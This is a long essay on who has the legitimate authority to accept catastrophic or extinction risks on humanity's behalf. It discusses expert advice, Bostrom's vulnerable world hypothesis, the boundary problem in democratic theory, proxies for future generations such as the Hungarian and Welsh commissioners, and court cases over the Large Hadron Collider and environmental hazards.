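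Researchers can also say that they only give advice. Cremer and Kemp answer that this advice is increasingly influential. For example, a report by the UN secretary-general has discussed existential risk, and Boris Johnson cited Ord when he was prime minister. But Estlund objects to experts who want people to obey them, and a researcher who persuades a minister has influence without claiming a right to be obeyed. Ministers also hear from many other people. The charge that researchers are making the decision is fair when officials adopt a probability without noticing the moral judgments built into it, because the researchers have then decided part of the question without anyone realising.

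It may even be good for an unusual minority to dominate a small field. People who care intensely about the far future are likely to study extinction, while others study malaria or prison reform, and everyone benefits from this division of labour. This is a persuasive defence of unrepresentative research, but it doesn't apply to policies such as constant surveillance that would impose large burdens on people with different values, because those people should have a say in such policies.

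The public may want more risk than the researchers do, which would be the most awkward outcome for Cremer and Kemp. They expect the reverse, because citizens tend to oppose the use of nuclear weapons and citizens' assemblies have recommended strong action on climate change. Recent American polls on AI also support this expectation. But voters give governments little credit for preventing disasters, and Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues ranked extinction below law and order. If an informed assembly chose a dangerous technology, Cremer and Kemp would have to accept the choice or admit that some limits don't depend on democratic approval.

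They also argue that democracies will make fewer mistakes in the long run, because groups whose members think differently solve problems better. This argument relies on Hong and Page's theorem, which is too weak to show that the public would judge extinction risks better than specialists. Their case for asking the public is stronger on questions about values or measures that restrict people's freedom.

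### Emergency power

Cremer and Kemp worry most that attempts to prevent extinction could themselves do great harm. Governments tend to respond to threats by taking more power, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and it became part of the legal basis for mass surveillance. The danger of a sudden nuclear attack helped justify letting the president alone order a launch, a power Richard Nixon described when he boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes.

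They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disasters' severity. This gives no support to the idea that emergency powers save lives. It doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, though, since governments that were coping badly may have used more of them.

Their main example of dangerous advice is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. But Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and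 a piece of metal. Other scientists would eventually have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization if they could.

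If one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction, there are 8,000 such people worldwide. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. Civilization could survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but it might not survive if just one released a pathogen that kills billions. The threat of punishment won't deter people who don't mind dying.

Bostrom therefore considers a kind of policing that no state has attempted. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in when it finds some. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Policing individuals would not stop governments from attacking each other, so he also considers a global authority that could restrain states and compel them to watch their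 citizens.

Cremer and Kemp describe this surveillance as Bostrom's preferred solution, which is not quite fair. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says he omits most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance because they are already well known. He makes the conditional claim that the likelier the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason for such powers. Most people would probably agree that there was a strong reason for them if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

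But the condition is hard to apply. Bostrom notes that surveillance might have to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology. Governments would then ask people to give up their privacy when the evidence of danger was weakest and reasonable people had most cause to object. He also imagines states locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If each prisoner's chance were only slightly above 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 would never have tried.

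Power on this scale would itself be a catastrophic risk. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Cremer and Kemp add that armies, powerful states and large technology companies create most of the hazards and would also control the surveillance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that global surveillance would cut the chance of civilization collapsing this century from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of a permanent world tyranny from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. The combined risk would fall from 6 per cent to 5 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a permanent tyranny would be compared with a collapse from which survivors might recover. Security experts have no special authority to make that judgment. The public also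 could not vote the tyranny out if it later changed its mind.

Bostrom also suggests narrower precautions. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in some biological laboratories, and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. These measures would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass and a battery, but a legislature could pass them as ordinary laws and repeal them if they did more harm than good.

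## Whose agreement counts: other countries and future generations

If Congress debated and then licensed the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, and most Americans were in favour, the Americans who opposed it would have little reason to call the decision illegitimate. But 96 per cent of the people at risk live outside the United States and would have had no vote. Estlund's reply to outvoted citizens, that they may win next time, does not apply to people who never get to vote.

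Letting everyone concerned vote would require first deciding who is concerned, which a vote can't settle. If Americans voted on whether to include Canadians, Canadians could object that they had no say in that vote. If Canadians took part, someone must already have decided to include them and not Mexicans. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that comes from a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan. Whelan wrote that however fairly a community votes, the results depend on earlier and "inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to it.

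Most of today's borders came from wars, treaties and royal marriages, but this matters less for ordinary laws than one might expect. The political theorist Robert Goodin explains in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who live near each other usually have more frequent, certain, deep and wide-ranging dealings, so they have good reason to make rules together. But he thinks nearness was only ever a rough sign of these dealings, and it is no guide to who should decide about a technology that could kill a farmer in Malawi as easily as one in Nevada.

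### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin's 2007 article "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" points out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. Goodin therefore argued that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

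This is a problem for smaller hazards, such as Thomson's log on the road, which very slightly endangers a man in Hong Kong, but not for the example technology, which really does endanger everyone. A minimum size for effects that count would help, but Goodin's four features don't supply an obvious one. The technology's effect on the farmer is as deep as an effect can be, but it will almost certainly never happen. Saying that the technology affects her anyway means treating exposure to a risk as an effect in itself, which Thomson would dispute.

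The principle is also hard to reconcile with equal votes. If people get a say because they have a stake, it seems that those with larger stakes should get a larger say. Goodin answers that a parliament deals with so many subjects that people's stakes roughly even out, though this would not work for a body with a single task, such as a water board. A world body that dealt only with extinction might be an exception, since everyone could lose their life, but the gains would still be unequal. If the technology would prevent deaths from disease, a ban would also affect patients in other countries, so the principle gives foreigners a say over bans as well as licences.

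Goodin proposes a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders could vote for representatives. Americans would have about 4 per cent of the votes. Goodin doesn't expect them to welcome this, and compares today's voters to the middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 and were reluctant to extend it to others.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone the law binds. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, ranks these two principles as the leading candidates, ahead of the view that people who share a nationality or culture should decide together. A plausible rationale for the all-subjected principle is that laws give people orders backed by force, whereas a new bakery may ruin an old one without ordering the old baker to do anything.

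This principle also covers more people than it first appears to. Goodin notes that states commonly claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad. The farmer in Malawi is therefore subject to American law on forged dollars and, under this principle, should have a vote on it. But a licence to run the technology in Nevada doesn't order her to do anything, so the principle gives her no say over it, despite the risk to her life. A defender could reply that American law does bind her to leave the plant alone, since it would claim to punish her if she plotted to sabotage it. But the same is true of every other building in America, so this reply brings back the unlimited electorate.

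*Who Should Decide?* concludes that neither principle suits every case. *Defining the demos* (2012) proposes asking what a people may do instead of who belongs to it, partly because many beings with interests, such as infants, can't take part in decisions. On this approach, Americans need not give Malawians a vote on American schools, but there are limits on what Americans may do to Malawians, regardless of who votes. This seems the most natural way to think about extinction. However, every country puts outsiders at some risk, even if only by flying aircraft over them, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

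### Governments as representatives

States can already agree on such limits by negotiating treaties on behalf of their citizens. This requires no world electorate, and it is roughly what Christiano recommends for now. It has sometimes worked. In 1963, after worldwide alarm about fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France and China didn't sign, and tested weapons there for years afterwards.

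A government that its citizens can't remove represents them poorly, and by most counts more than half of humanity lives under one. Even democracies don't negotiate as equals. Malawi's government, for example, might drop a justified objection in return for debt relief.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons also shows how hard it is to count governments' agreement. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. They were most of the world's states but had less than half of its people, because India, China and the United States were not among them. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined this one.

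### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't negotiate. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, expect them to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If each of the 10 trillion people who might live in the next 100,000 years had a proxy vote, the living would hold fewer than one vote in 1,000 and could lose on every question, including their pensions, and few people would call that arrangement democratic. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, sets future generations aside as a separate boundary problem because they can take part only through proxies.

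It is unclear on whose behalf a proxy for future generations would object to human extinction. If people today bury nuclear waste carelessly, someone in 2300 may drink poisoned water and have a complaint, but if people today cause extinction, nobody will exist in 2300 to complain. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* describes such a disaster as "robbing trillions of future people of happy lives", yet these people would never exist, so they could not be victims of a robbery.

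One answer is that extinction wrongs only people who exist at some point. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defended a view of this kind in 2017, on contractualist grounds. Someone who never exists can't reject a principle, so extinction is wrong only because of what it does to actual people, such as killing them early. On this view, using the example technology is wrong, but there is much less wrong with a generation freely deciding to have no children.

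Others think extinction is bad even if it is bad for nobody, because a world with good lives in it is better than an empty one. This view explains why extinction seems so much worse than a disaster that humanity survives. It also suggests that couples have a moral reason to have more children simply because the children would be happy, a conclusion many people reject.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) argues that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if they knew humanity would die out soon after them. This gives present voters a strong reason to care about humanity's survival, but the reason concerns their own lives, and they could decide to set it aside.

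The case for representing future people doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this, because many victims of a later disaster will exist by the time it happens. Take a steady population of 8 billion in which everyone lives to 80. The example technology would cause about 800,000 expected deaths over a century. Forty years after the vote, half of the people at risk would have been born since, and after 80 years all of them would. Averaged over the century, the share is 60 per cent, so

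0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 expected deaths

would be among people who were not yet born when the voters approved the technology.

Future people killed in a catastrophe would have the same complaint as anyone else who is killed. A sceptic could object by raising what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large new industry changes who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the victims would never have been born without it, and arguably it did not make them worse off. But consider a case like one Gregory Kavka used in 1982, in which a couple conceives a child in order to sell it into slavery. They wrong the child, even though it would not otherwise have existed.

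### What proxies have been able to do

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs, who study long-term trends and draft parliament's reply to each government's report on the future. The committee seldom handles bills and can't block them. It has outlasted many governments, but its effect on particular laws is hard to trace.

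Hungary gave its proxy much stronger powers. From 2008, a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, with a staff of 35, could enter any premises, comment on draft laws, challenge laws in the Constitutional Court and ask ordinary courts to stop activities that harmed the environment. Tóth Ambrusné, who worked in the office, reports in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (2010) that it received 422 complaints by the end of 2009, completed 97 investigations and found improprieties in 26 cases. After one investigation, a Budapest district held back a plan for denser building beside a crowded motorway. Parliament passed the 2010 budget despite the commissioner's objections. Most of the cases described were about matters like noise, water and planning, so they give little indication of how such an office would handle a risk of extinction.

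Hungary's new constitution downgraded the post of commissioner for future generations in January 2012, and the commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, announced his resignation that August, according to *The End of a New Hope* (Kiss, 2012). A deputy to the general ombudsman now does the job. Israel's commissioner, who could delay legislation, lasted only from 2001 to 2006. John and MacAskill infer that proxies with decisive powers are at present too partisan to survive an election. Two cases are thin evidence, and Hungary reorganised its whole system of ombudsmen at the same time, so the commissioner's powers may not have been the reason for the downgrade.

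Wales deliberately chose a weaker model. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies, now 55 of them, to take account of long-term needs, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them. The commissioner's strongest power is to review how a body applies the Act, and commissioners have used it twice. It is unclear how strong this power is. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, states that bodies must take "all reasonable steps" to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner, Derek Walker, told a Senedd committee that bodies only have to respond to them.

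*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee, finds that progress under the Act has been mixed. Wales's Auditor General thought the Act was influencing planning but not driving the system-wide change its supporters had intended. Several witnesses said it was difficult to show that the Act had caused any particular decision. The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, and ministers control the office's budget. Witnesses also noted that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, although courts in some other countries have ruled on duties to future generations. The committee recommended considering whether the commissioner should be able to bring legal challenges.

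The Act doesn't cover the Senedd itself, and the Institute of Welsh Affairs' *A Senedd that works for Future Generations* (2026) argues for a committee like Finland's to fill that gap. The Act also doesn't cover Britain's nuclear weapons, because the UK government controls defence.

In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take more account of the long term. The declaration isn't legally binding and sets no limit on any risk. The General Assembly plans to review progress in 2028, so it is too early to look for much effect.

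John and MacAskill think modest reforms should come first. They want governments to set up independent research institutes on long-term issues and to require an assessment of any bill's significant effects on future generations. They also propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot for about two years, who would give non-binding advice. They cite as a precedent the Irish citizens' assembly that led to the referendum removing Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. That case shows that such advice can move a government, though the issue mattered directly to living voters. Even modest reforms can be reversed. Congress abolished the US Office of Technology Assessment, one of their models for the research institutes, in 1995, after it had produced about 750 studies.

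Their boldest idea, which they call speculative, is an upper house devoted to future generations that could reject any bill. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts. Decades later, officials would set the members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. The pensions might improve policy on soil or public debt, but they would give members no incentive to avoid extinction. Members who approved a reckless risk of extinction would probably still collect their pensions, because the disaster probably wouldn't happen, and if it did, nobody would be alive to penalise them.

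### Whether a proxy is a guardian

The Welsh Act makes the commissioner a "guardian of the interests of future generations". Dahl used the word "guardian" for the wise elite whose rule he rejected, and the resemblance is uncomfortable. The unborn can't choose, correct or dismiss their proxy, so Estlund's question about what makes experts boss also applies to the commissioner.

In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), the interviewer asks Fülöp whether his office was forced to be technocratic. He answers that it relied on open deliberation and on local communities, who knew their own environmental problems best. That is a good defence of the office's methods, but those communities consisted of living people. Choosing proxies by lot has the same limitation, because it samples today's public.

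A better defence of these proxies is that most of them didn't rule. Hungary's commissioner could ask a court to stop a project, but the judge decided. The Welsh commissioner can demand an answer. Elected politicians can change or abolish such offices, as Hungary's did, so in Dahl's terms the proxies are officials with delegated authority. But this makes them depend on the same short-sighted politics they are supposed to correct. John and MacAskill's upper house would be less dependent, but only by coming much closer to guardianship.

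How much power a proxy should have also depends on how much the proxy has to guess. A proxy can safely assume that people in 2200 will want clean water and will not want to be killed. But if the example technology also cured diseases, one honest proxy might oppose it because of the risk, while another, with transhumanist views, might call a ban a catastrophe for posterity. Neither could check with the people they represented. On such questions a proxy's opinion has no more authority than any other citizen's, so a power to delay a decision and demand reasons is easier to justify than a veto.

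People in other countries can say for themselves what they want, either through their governments or in something like the global citizens' assembly that some people propose for AI.

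## How courts review government decisions about catastrophic hazards

People who think their government has accepted too much risk on their behalf can also go to court. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. In the United States, a plaintiff has to show a personal stake in the case, find a law that the government may have broken, persuade the judges not to simply accept the agency's view, and obtain an order that makes a difference. Courts developed these requirements for problems like polluted rivers and unsafe cars, and each one is hard to apply to a tiny chance of killing everyone.

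### Who may sue

To bring a case, a plaintiff needs a sufficient stake in it, which lawyers call standing. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury, or be about to suffer one, that the defendant caused and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy. Someone exposed to a small risk hasn't been hurt yet and probably never will be, so courts have had to decide when a risk counts as an injury.

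In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled both ways on whether a small added risk of illness gives a group standing to sue. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed American farmers to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the decision. In March the court dismissed the case because the added risk of skin cancer and other illnesses was too speculative, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. In August it reversed that ruling. Judge Randolph (2006) explained in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the first ruling had used the risk per year, but the EPA's own expert now said that a lifetime was the more appropriate period. Over a lifetime, the decision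 gave each person a 1 in 200,000 chance of non-fatal skin cancer by the industry's estimate, or 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. At those rates, two to four of the NRDC's nearly half a million members would be expected to develop this cancer, which was enough for standing.

The technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone seems to pass this test easily, but the court's inference about the members doesn't carry over to it. Over 80 years, the technology gives each person about a 1 in 12,500 chance of death, which is at least ten times the risk in the NRDC case, and the outcome is much worse. In the NRDC case, if each member's risk of cancer is independent of the others', the chance that at least one member will get it is above 90 per cent. The technology has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of killing all half a million members, and otherwise it kills none of them. The expected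 number of deaths is 40, but nobody can infer that any member will be harmed.

The same court made this difference more important in a 2007 case about tyre-pressure warnings in cars. It said that plaintiffs must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. *Risky Business?* (2008) records a seminar that September at which lawyers debated the new rule. Plaintiffs challenging the example technology would probably fail the second part, although the Supreme Court had described a remote risk of catastrophe as real in a climate ruling that spring.

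Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, did worse than the NRDC. They alleged that the collider might destroy the Earth by making strange matter, a black hole or magnetic monopoles. They lost at trial, and Wagner appealed. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held, on different grounds, that Wagner had no standing, because injury requires "some credible threat of harm" and he had alleged only potential consequences. Wagner would have lost even with a credible threat, because the American government did not control the collider. Its failure to write an environmental report therefore could not cause the Earth's destruction, and a court order against the government would not bind CERN, the European laboratory that ran the collider.

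The judges were probably right that the physics did not support a credible threat. But in their short ruling, which is not a binding precedent, they did not discuss whether a plaintiff should need less evidence when the alleged harm is greater. Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had filed a brief for several physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs' injury was not particular to them. That objection fits poorly with a claim that everyone will die. The Supreme Court has accepted that a widely shared harm can still be concrete enough for a lawsuit, and a person's own death is clearly a concrete injury.

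The "credible threat" test can also defeat plaintiffs who fear a well-understood hazard. In 2025 environmental groups sued the EPA over hydrogen fluoride, which some oil refineries use and which can form a lethal cloud if it leaks. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit in June 2026, though the groups may amend it. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), the court found that they had not alleged a credible threat that "a probabilistic harm will materialize". This ruling is more discouraging for future plaintiffs than the one about the collider, because a chemical leak could happen without any new physics.

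### Finding a law that applies

Congress has passed no general law against endangering humanity. Plaintiffs often turn to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them but does not forbid harmful projects.

Sancho and Wagner's case failed at trial because the collider was not a "major Federal action". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, the trial judge, Gillmor (2008), considered the US government's funding and control of the project. The government had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The court therefore had no jurisdiction, and Gillmor did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. She acknowledged that the debate over the collider "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged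 in the political process.

This reading of NEPA is reasonable, but it makes a project's danger irrelevant to whether the act applies. If the United States pays 9 per cent of the cost and has no control over the project, the act does not apply, even if the project threatens the planet. In 2023 Congress wrote a similar requirement of substantial federal control into the act.

Even when NEPA applies, it is difficult to apply to risk. After the accident at Three Mile Island, local residents argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health, and that the government had to study this harm. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it did not, reasoning that a risk of an accident is not itself an effect on the physical environment. Agencies still had to consider the effects of the accidents themselves. From 1986, a federal regulation required them to include catastrophic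 effects of low probability if credible scientific evidence supported them, but the White House office responsible withdrew it in 2025 along with its other NEPA regulations.

American judges have also declined to apply international standards. The NRDC established standing in 2006 but lost its case because it relied on decisions that the 189 nations in the ozone treaty had reached by consensus. Randolph held that these decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. Treating them as law might mean that Congress had handed its power to an international body. Gillmor refused to apply European documents on precaution because nothing had made them part of American law.

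Suing the laboratory itself was hardly easier. Eric Johnson, a law professor, explains in *The Black Hole Case* that treaties protect CERN from the courts of France and Switzerland, where the collider is. Johnson thought an Illinois court might have had jurisdiction, because a laboratory there was to process much of the collider's data. The plaintiffs would then have had to ask for an order against negligence that had not yet hurt anyone, and American courts seldom grant such orders.

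### The German complaint

Germany's constitution offers a more promising basis for a claim because it obliges the state to protect people's right to life. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the German courts to make the government press for lower collision energies. She lost in the lower courts, and the constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to hear her case.

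Its reasons are more interesting than the Ninth Circuit's. It explained that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic consequences, current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule them out. Where experts discuss such an outcome as a real possibility, or cannot fully exclude it, the government must take precautions and must not take part in the project. But citizens have to accept the uncertainty that no science can remove.

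The woman still had to explain coherently how the disaster might happen, even though the alleged harm was the end of the Earth. If the court waived this requirement, anyone could block any experiment by inventing a catastrophe. She relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or even outlined. In the English wording of *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she was "unable to give a coherent account" of the disaster she feared. A German court later rejected the complaint too, relying on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

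The constitutional court distinguished the collider case from its earlier cases on nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and the question was whether engineers could contain it. The example technology is more like a reactor, because its operators accept that it could kill everyone. It is unclear whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance counts as practically ruled out, and the court gave no number. The court also left open whether the state's duty extends to dangers from an international organisation that Germany belongs to.

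### How closely judges look

If a plaintiff gets this far, the court defers to the agency, meaning that it accepts the agency's judgment unless it is clearly unreasonable. The leading American case on uncertain science is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of nuclear waste when it licensed reactors. It assumed, for every plant, that waste in permanent storage would release no radioactivity. It admitted that this was uncertain, but thought the uncertainty was too small to affect any single licence.

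A lower court struck down the assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The assumption also had a limited purpose, and the commission had overestimated releases elsewhere in its calculations. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for this waste, so the assumption remains untested.

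The ruling in *Baltimore Gas* makes sense if judges would otherwise have to predict the behaviour of buried waste themselves. But it gives agencies the most freedom on the questions where their expertise is least reliable. Judges may examine an agency's figures on valve failures more closely than its estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe, even though it has counted thousands of valve failures and has no such record for the catastrophe. The ruling is easier to defend as a rule about honesty, because the commission had disclosed the uncertainty and explained why it went ahead. An agency that hid its doubts would have a weaker claim to deference.

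In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over who should pay for observers on fishing boats, the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They still defer to agencies on facts, and Congress can still give an agency discretion.

Suppose a law allows the example technology only if it gives the public "adequate protection", a phrase from American nuclear law. Judges would decide for themselves whether that phrase lets the agency weigh profits against deaths. They would still mostly defer to the agency's finding that the yearly risk is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. They would probably also accept its view that one in a million is adequate, because the phrase is vague enough to leave the agency a good deal of choice. So *Loper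 Bright* gives judges more say over what the legal standard means, but little more over the estimate of risk or the choice of an acceptable level.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened deference under NEPA. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court held that the review should have said more about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The majority told courts to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend and how much detail it needs, and said agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. An agency must still act reasonably and explain its decisions, but it could now more easily leave out a danger that depends on how someone else later uses a technology.

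### Stopping an experiment

Plaintiffs sometimes win. In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants and other crops with bacteria they had engineered to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines on recombinant DNA originally banned such releases, approved the test in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under NEPA.

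In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the appeals court in Washington upheld an order stopping the experiment. NIH had addressed the danger that the bacteria might spread with little more than a statement that few would travel and survive. The judges ruled that NIH had not properly considered whether the experiment was dangerous, but they did not find that it was. They also lifted a broader ban on NIH approving other releases. Scientists sprayed the bacteria in California in 1987, with no apparent harm.

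The case shows that judges can enforce a duty to consider a small chance of serious damage without knowing much microbiology. It is still good authority against an agency that has hardly looked at a danger. But under *Seven County*, a flawed review does not necessarily invalidate a project's approval unless the agency might have decided differently after a better one. A victory under NEPA usually only delays a project. If NIH had written a thorough report and then approved the same experiment, the plaintiffs would probably have had no further claim under the act.

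Plaintiffs who fear extinction need a court order before the trial ends, since a later victory might come too late. Johnson describes one test under which judges grant such an order if the case raises "serious questions" and the plaintiff would suffer much greater hardship than the defendant. Extinction would be a far greater hardship than a halt to physicists' work, so the outcome under this test depends on whether the questions are serious. The Supreme Court set a stricter standard in a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales. It required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, and a one-in-a-million chance does not meet that standard if "likely" has its ordinary meaning.

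Johnson found a more encouraging precedent from 1946. A Kentucky coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine, on a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop it, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also close the railway, since trains kill people. But the appeals court considered how bad the accident would be as well as how likely it was, which the Ninth Circuit did not do in *Sancho*.

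### Judging the people behind the science

Johnson thinks the usual ways of handling expert evidence fail in a case like the collider's. American judges may ask whether a theory is testable, but here the decisive test is to run the collider, which the plaintiffs want to prevent. Judges may also ask whether most specialists accept the theory, but the plaintiffs claim that those specialists have misjudged their own experiment. A judge who tried to check the physics might have only ten days before the first hearing.

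Johnson proposes that judges assess the people and institutions behind the science. They would ask how new and unsettled the underlying theory is, how many places a mistake could go unnoticed, whether the group discourages doubt, and who gains from a finding of safety. Courts are used to such questions and can compel witnesses to testify and laboratories to hand over documents. Johnson's model is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

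These tests cast more doubt on CERN than on its physics. The reasons for thinking black holes were no threat had changed repeatedly within a decade. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the subject had some connection with CERN, and Johnson remarks that a drug company that relied on such a review would cause a scandal. Some of the other evidence is weak. A CERN physicist asked an audience to raise their hands if they thought black holes would be stable, and joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, but it may have been only a joke. He concluded that the question deserved a proper hearing, not that a judge should stop the collider.

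The proposal is useful because evidence of bias and haste can show a judge that a safety argument is more likely to be flawed. But a judge can learn almost nothing from it about how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed, which again depends on the physics. A complacent laboratory may be running a harmless machine. The *Columbia* investigators also knew a disaster had happened when they looked for its causes, and most large organisations would look bad under that kind of scrutiny. Johnson's evidence would therefore justify ordering an independent review more easily than a permanent ban. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested one form of review, in which one team assesses the danger objectively and another tries to prove that the experiment is unsafe.

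In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the federal judge Richard Posner argued that too few lawyers and judges understand science well enough to deal with catastrophic risks. He wanted lawyers to have more scientific training, which would make those who became judges harder to impress with jargon, and he discussed setting up a specialised science court.

Posner's own analysis of the Brookhaven collider shows where that training stops helping. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion over ten years. He then assumed a one-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction, and valued the loss at $500 trillion:

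$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million.

The collider therefore seemed not worth running. But Posner admitted that his figure of $250 million for the yearly benefit was arbitrary. Johnson changed it to $350 million, cut the value of each life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. A scientifically trained judge would see at once how easily the result changes, but would know no better than anyone else what a life or a discovery is worth.

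### Why let judges decide at all

Federal judges are unelected, serve for life and are not experts on catastrophe. If understanding reactors does not entitle engineers to set the acceptable level of risk, it is hard to see why legal training would entitle judges to set it. A judge who banned the example technology because a one-in-a-million risk seemed too high would face Estlund's question about why expertise should give anyone authority over others.

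The usual reply is that judges can make officials explain how they set the level without setting it themselves. The court did this in *Heckler*, and Congress could have changed the law if it disliked the result. After the Brookhaven physicists withdrew their claim of a comfortable margin, for example, a court could have required officials to say what chance of disaster they were accepting and why. Congress and the public would then have had something definite to object to.

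When courts make agencies explain their decisions, they delay useful projects as well as reckless ones, and an agency that fears a lawsuit may bury its main judgment in thousands of pages. Courts are also more willing to review a decision to act than a decision to do nothing, which is a problem if the greater danger is failing to prepare for a pandemic. Requiring explanations still seems right on balance, because the public can reject an official's reasons even after a court upholds the decision.

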